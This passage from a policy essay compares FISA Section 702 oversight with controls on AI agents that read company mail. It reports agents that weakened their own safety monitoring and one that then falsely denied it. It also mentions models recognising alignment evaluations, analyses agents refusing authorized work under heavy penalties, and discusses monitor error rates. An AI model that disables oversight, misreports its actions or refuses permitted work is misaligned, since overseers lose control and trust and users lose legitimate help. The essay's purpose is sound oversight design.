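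| What did they search for? | The search term | Every tool call, with all its details |
| Why this person? | The user's written reason | The nine orders from which the assistant took her name |
| What were the limits? | The approval and its date | The policy in force at each step, and every change to it |
| What did they read? | Little beyond some later steps, such as sorting the results | The identification number of each message that entered the context window |
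| What happened to it? | Nothing about later conversations | Each answer, saved note and outgoing message |
| What did the system refuse? | Not searches that the user decided against | Every blocked call, and what the assistant tried next |

The last row is useful because a series of refusals can reveal a bad policy or a persistent agent before anything goes wrong. The log should also record the model version and any change to the monitoring.

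The program that runs the agent should write the log, and the model should have no power to edit it. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if someone later deletes or alters an entry. This protects only what the program recorded, so the firm would still need to compare the log with the mail server's records.

### Monitors that read every step

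Automated monitors can check 50,000 tool calls a day, which is more than people can read. Some monitors apply fixed rules, such as sending an alert when most of the messages in a task come from one employee. Others use a language model to judge whether a step fits the request.

The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of overreaching ones. A monitor with the same error rates would leave people to clear the ordinary actions it wrongly flagged and find the overreaching ones it missed.

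| Violations among 50,000 calls | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 581 | 197 | 75% |
| 10 | About 8 | 200 | 4% |

On the bad day, an auditor could find most of the problems by reading 778 alerts. On the good day, the monitor still catches far more than a 2 percent sample would, but the auditor has to dismiss 24 false alarms for each real one. So auditors are more likely to stop paying attention as the assistant improves. These error rates come from coding tasks, and a monitor might be considerably worse at judging whether an assistant needed to read a message.

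The FBI has nothing comparable. RISAA required a study of software that would check the bureau's searches in near real time. According to the oversight board's staff, ODNI concluded in May 2025 that the bureau lacked the resources to install such software within a year.

An agent with enough access may change the monitor, a danger that does not arise with the FBI's logs. In October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, the agent must not be able to reach the monitor's settings, and auditors cannot accept its own account of what it did in place of the log.

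The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In 96 percent of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A firm that stages a violation to test its monitor therefore has the same problem Anthropic had with its sandbox tests.

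A monitor that tries to detect a model's intentions may depend on what the model writes about them. This is less of a problem for purpose limitation than for some other areas of safety. For example, if an assistant opens a purchasing manager's letters to her sister, the mail server records it, whatever the model was thinking.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 two leading AI developers also gave outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

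OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A METR assessment from the same month shows how much redaction can matter. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers cannot check the part of the argument that persuaded METR. They can still read METR's conclusions, and METR also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration.

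The next table compares these assessors with the overseers of Section 702.

| Overseer | Who employs it | What it sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI auditors | The FBI | Data from both search systems | The FBI; findings go to its lawyers |
| NSD | The Justice Department, which also contains the FBI | Logs from the FBI, without access to the systems | NSD must tell the court and Congress; the public sees what officials declassify |
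| Justice Department's inspector general | The same department, in a separate office | NSD's data and findings, documents and interviews | The inspector general, after a classification review |
| FISC | The judiciary | What the government reports | The court writes the opinion; the executive branch releases it |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Much of what an employee can see | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
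| OpenAI's assessors | Their own organizations | Material within an agreed scope | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

METR's staff are better placed than NSD because they don't work for the company they examine and can look around inside it. NSD has the stronger duty, because Rule 13(b) requires it to report each violation to a court that can refuse to approve the program. Outside reviews of AI developers depend on agreements with those developers, and no court receives the results.

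These assessors also study the developers and their models, so they will not notice that an assistant at a customer's office read 2,400 messages to explain a late contract. The firm needs its own auditor, who should get the mail server's records directly instead of through the team that runs the assistant, and should not report to the managers who use it. The auditor should also be free to tell employees when the assistant has read their mail without good reason. Otherwise the purchasing manager, who knows best which of her messages were unrelated to the contract, would probably never hear about the search.

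## Penalties, incentives and the power to change the purpose

In June 2023, the FBI adopted a set scale of consequences for staff who run improper searches, after members of Congress asked what, if anything, happened to those who broke the query rules. In July 2024, it added consequences for people who approve improper searches.

### What a bad query costs an FBI employee

FBI lawyers first look into the violation and let the employee explain. An assistant director then decides whether the employee was negligent. If the violation looks deliberate or reckless, the case goes to the bureau's Inspection Division, and the employee loses access to FISA data until the matter is closed. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General describes an escalating scale for negligence:

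| Negligent violations within 24 months | Consequence |
|---|---|
| First | No access to FISA data until the employee has retaken all mandatory training and had individual counseling from an FBI lawyer |
| Second | The same, plus attending an NSD review and getting a lawyer's approval for every query for between two weeks and a year |
| Third | No access while an assistant director reviews the employee's whole query record and decides whether to restore it, with a performance plan, or to refer the case as possible recklessness |

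Field office heads must hold meetings on FISA compliance at least twice a year, and their performance on this measure can affect their bonuses and promotions. The inspector general could not tell whether this had improved compliance. Witnesses mostly valued the meetings for keeping office heads informed.

The FBI decided more than 800 matters between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. Five of the six employees had not applied the query standard thoughtfully, and some had run searches that FBI training gives as examples of what not to do. The sixth had labeled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason. By the time of the inspector general's review, nobody had reached the second step. The bureau had referred one employee to the Inspection Division, who may have deliberately avoided getting approval for searches about journalists.

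For most staff, the investigation is a bigger deterrent than the penalty. The FBI can suspend an employee's access while it investigates, and some employees waited months for a decision. It sometimes waives the suspension for obvious typing errors and has since created a faster process for handling those errors.

### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

Retraining does not stop people who know the rules and ignore them. In September 2013 George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley about 12 substantiated cases of intentional misuse since the start of 2003. Several involved partners or former partners.

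On his first day with access to the collection system, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend. A routine review of queries revealed the searches four days later. The military reduced his rank, halved his pay for two months, and gave him 45 days of restriction and extra duty. Another employee monitored the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003. The NSA learned of it only because one of the women, who worked for the US government and was in a relationship with him, told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls. A third employee targeted a foreign number she had found in her husband's phone.

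Several of the employees revealed their own conduct, in some cases around the time of the agency's required polygraph tests. Several resigned or retired before the NSA could discipline them, and Ellard reported no prosecutions.

Twelve cases in a decade is very few for an agency of that size, but it is a minimum, because some cases came to light only through confessions or a girlfriend's suspicions. The first-day case is more encouraging, because the review found it within days. A review of that kind would probably have done more than a harsher penalty to stop the man who listened for five years, since he had little reason to expect anyone to notice.

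### "FISA jail"

Many FBI and Justice Department officials now worry that staff search too little. Several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues used the phrase "FISA jail" for the consequences of a bad query. They attributed the fall in searches to the paperwork, fear of discipline, and "audit fatigue" from answering repeated questions about old searches.

An employee's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that a search finds something useful, *b* the benefit of that to the employee, *c* the cost of the paperwork, *q* the chance that an auditor objects, and *d* the cost of the resulting investigation. A self-interested employee searches only if

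p · b > c + q · d

A search that would stop an attack benefits the public by far more than *b*, so the employee may skip searches that the public would want. A lawyer's approval raises *c* but should lower *q*. A stricter penalty only raises *d*, unless it also makes people more careful.

Nobody has measured how much any of this matters, and the FBI, NSD and the inspector general had not studied the decline. Some later figures are evidence against a general reluctance to search. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that between 2024 and 2025, searches about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects, which need the most approval, rose from 227 to 839, and batch searches rose from 673 to 3,486. The FBI suggested that staff had become used to the rules and had more operational need, but it had not surveyed them. Part of the rise in batch searches came from the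 FBI's duty to find evidence for court cases.

The Justice Department has also heard anecdotes of FBI staff reading Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. If that is common, the penalties have made privacy worse. An FBI agent who reads all of a foreign officer's messages to find those from a turbine engineer also reads those from a dentist, and auditors have no query to check.

The FBI could have reviewers take a sample of 200 open investigations and list the searches that would have met the standard but that nobody ran. The reviewers could then run those searches and count how many produced something an investigator needed.

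### Agents that refuse proper requests

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model. Suppose they give it a reward *R* for completing a proper request, a penalty *P* for completing an improper one, and nothing for refusing. If the model estimates that a request has a probability *v* of being improper, it does best to go ahead only when

(1 − v) · R > v · P, or v < R / (R + P)

If the penalty equals the reward, the model refuses requests it rates as more likely improper than proper. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it refuses any request it rates as having more than a 10 percent chance of being improper, including those it rates as 85 percent likely to be proper.

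Raising the penalty therefore makes an agent open fewer records it shouldn't, but also refuse more work it is authorized to do. In Zhao and Lin's tests, for example, GPT 6.2 Sol was far more careful about reading records than Gemini 4 Neon but refused much more of the authorized work. An agent can reduce both errors only by becoming less uncertain, for instance by looking up who may open a record before deciding whether to open it.

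Almost every witness the inspector general interviewed thought FBI staff would benefit from a practice system where mistakes had no consequences, but the bureau's main search system is too old to include one.

Wrongful refusals harm users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

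A firm can estimate how often its agent wrongly refuses requests by having reviewers judge a sample of the refusals in the agent's log.

### What takes the place of discipline

Taking away an FBI employee's access prevents another violation and gives colleagues a reason to be careful. Taking away an AI agent's access only prevents another violation, so any deterrent has to work on the people who build the agent, configure it or give it tasks.

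| Measure | Who bears the cost | Does it change behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's access to some data | Employees who relied on it | It prevents a repeat there, but the model is no more careful elsewhere |
| Retrain the model | The developer | It can correct every copy, but may also cause wrongful refusals |
| Withdraw the model | The firm and everyone who uses it | It ends that model's errors, though a replacement may share them |
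| Make the firm liable | The firm's owners, and managers if the firm holds them responsible | It can lead to narrower permissions and better checks, if violations come to light |

Most firms rent their models and cannot retrain them, but they can change an agent's instructions the same day they find a fault. The developer learns of the fault only if somebody reports it, and a firm may be unwilling to share the private messages that would demonstrate it. Removing a model is slow when other software depends on it. When the US Defense Department decided in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, it allowed 180 days.

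Liability is the most promising of the four because the firm decides what the assistant can open. Under the GDPR, a firm that breaks the basic principles, including purpose limitation, can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But how well this deters firms depends on how likely they are to be caught. If the chance of a 20 million euro fine is one in a thousand, the expected cost is 20,000 euros, less than an auditor's salary.

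Liability would also work better if each party were liable for what it controlled. The firm chose the permissions, so it should be liable if the assistant could open the payroll folder without needing to. The developer should be liable for a fault it knew about and concealed. Ordinary discipline works on a manager who described a question about a colleague's health as scheduling, as it does at the FBI, because the manager could lose their job.

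### From a primary purpose to a significant one

All these penalties apply to people who search data outside the stated purpose. Someone with enough authority can change the purpose so that the same search is allowed.

FISA originally required officials to certify that "the purpose" of surveillance was foreign intelligence. Courts took this to mean the primary purpose. From 1995, Justice Department restrictions known as "the wall" limited contact between intelligence investigators and criminal prosecutors so that prosecutors could not steer the surveillance. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act changed the wording to "a significant purpose".

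The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court tried to keep some of the limits on prosecutors. In November 2002 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, in its first decision, *In re Sealed Case*, overruled that court. It held that the government may use FISA when it plans to prosecute a foreign agent, as long as it has a realistic option of dealing with that person in some other way. The government may not use FISA if its only aim is a prosecution, or to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence.

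The old test required intelligence to be the "primary" purpose, or more than half of the motive, while the new one requires only a "significant" purpose, or more than a trivial part of it. The 2024 ban on searches "solely" for evidence of a crime is weaker still, since it applies only when intelligence is no part of the motive. Nobody can measure these shares, but an official who has to defend a surveillance request will find "significant" much easier to satisfy than "primary".

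The case for the change was strong. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described how an FBI analyst in August 2001 kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar because she believed the rules required it. Al-Mihdhar became one of the hijackers a few weeks later. The commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules and that everyone involved was confused about what they could share. It wanted agencies to replace a culture of "need to know" with one of sharing.

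The episode is a good argument against unclear purpose rules, but a weaker one against purpose rules in general. The analyst read an unclear rule too strictly, and the FBI later read "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence" too loosely. Clearer wording would have helped in both cases. The commission also wrote that the executive should have to show that a new power really improves security and that its use is adequately supervised.

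### Drug traffickers and travelers

RISAA widened the purposes again in 2024 by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The addition covers the production, distribution and financing of synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine and other drugs that cause overdose deaths. Overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and Congress could hardly have anticipated fentanyl when it wrote the law in 2008, so it is reasonable that Congress can update the list.

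In February 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the government's new certification but rejected the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and minimizing the data. Information about an American counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to protect against the threat, and the court thought the proposed rules could let agencies share details that were merely relevant to prosecuting drug crimes. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the agencies wrote the necessity test into their rules and began documenting why they needed an American's information. The court approved the revised rules in April. It also required quarterly figures and random samples of queries, with the written reasons and results.

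The second addition concerns foreigners who apply to travel to the United States. The NSA already searched Section 702 data for applicants' links to terrorism, under a procedure that the court approved in 2023. RISAA required at least one agency's rules to enable vetting of all such travelers, but did not require anyone to vet them all. The NSA then got permission to look for links to drug trafficking too. It may not vet anyone it knows, or should know, to be in the United States.

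These searches examine a whole class of people for damaging information. The FBI did the same without permission when it searched for 70,000 identifiers of people with access to its buildings and computers, whereas the NSA asked for permission first. The court's outside advisers warned that using the drug data for vetting would expose more information about Americans, and the government responded by tightening the limits on sharing it.

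Even so, the purpose may be widening. The NSA told the board's staff that the expansion gave it an "unparalleled" ability to find links to "a myriad of transnational criminal activity", which sounds broader than terrorism and drugs. The two additions also differ in that the narcotics certification allows new collection under its own rules, while vetting is a further use of communications that agencies have already collected.

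### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

A supplier can also try to limit by contract how its model is used. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Defense Department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

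On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

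Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal.

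If both sides meant what they said, the restriction would have constrained the department little. They disagreed mainly about who would decide what it covered. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal definition, and a department official said Anthropic had suggested that the military call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the department's case that a supplier with control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not a company's chief executive.

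On the other hand, what counts as "lawful" can change. A contract for all lawful uses would have widened automatically in 2001 and 2024, when Congress changed what the agencies could do, while a fixed restriction would have required them to ask before going beyond it.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. According to its published account, the agreement allows use for all lawful purposes. After criticism, the company said it had added a term against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of US persons, and that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" matters because the agencies describe their collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater", though as the head of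 a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

The courts have since disagreed about the government's treatment of Anthropic, which challenged the department's use of two procurement laws in separate cases. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the designation under the first law was baseless. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

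The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it. In the meantime, the exclusion stands. Whatever the full court decides, the department can still choose a supplier with looser terms. The California judge, who ruled for Anthropic, said nobody disputes this.

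### Controls that bind the person in charge

Anthropic's restriction depended entirely on its customer's promise to follow it. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a deployed model. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. Anthropic might never have known if an official had used Claude for mass surveillance.

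Most controls in an office have the same weakness. They restrain the assistant and its users, but the firm's management can change the controls.

| Control | Can management get around it? |
|---|---|
| A policy for each task, enforced by software | Yes, by rewriting the permanent rules |
| Labels for readers and purposes | Yes, by relabeling the data |
| A log of every tool call | Yes, unless an outsider receives each entry as the software writes it |
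| A model trained to refuse some tasks | Often, by rewording the task or changing models |
| A filter on the supplier's own servers | Only by changing suppliers |
| Encryption with a key that somebody else holds | Only with that person's help |
| Deletion of every copy | No |

The filter gives a supplier the power that Anthropic lacked, but also lets it see what its customer is doing. A defense ministry or a law firm has good reason to refuse that. Shared keys avoid the problem. The firm could split the key to its health and personnel files into three parts, any two of which would open them, and give one each to the personnel director, the privacy officer and an employee representative. No single manager could then give the assistant access to the files.

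A firm also needs a way to change purposes for good reasons. Progent's solver lets a policy narrow automatically but requires approval for any change that would allow something new, and a firm could apply the same rule to its managers. Managers could tighten the assistant's permanent rules at any time, but to loosen the rules they would need the agreement of someone who does not report to them, and they would have to tell the staff. In an emergency, they could loosen the rules first and seek agreement within a day.

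Suppose the firm connected its assistant to everyone's mail to schedule meetings, and the directors now want it to predict who will resign. Under this rule they would have to explain why, and the outside approver could insist that the assistant use only messages written after the announcement. The approver could also set an expiry date, as Congress did for Section 702, so the directors would have to reapply after a year and show how the predictions had been useful.
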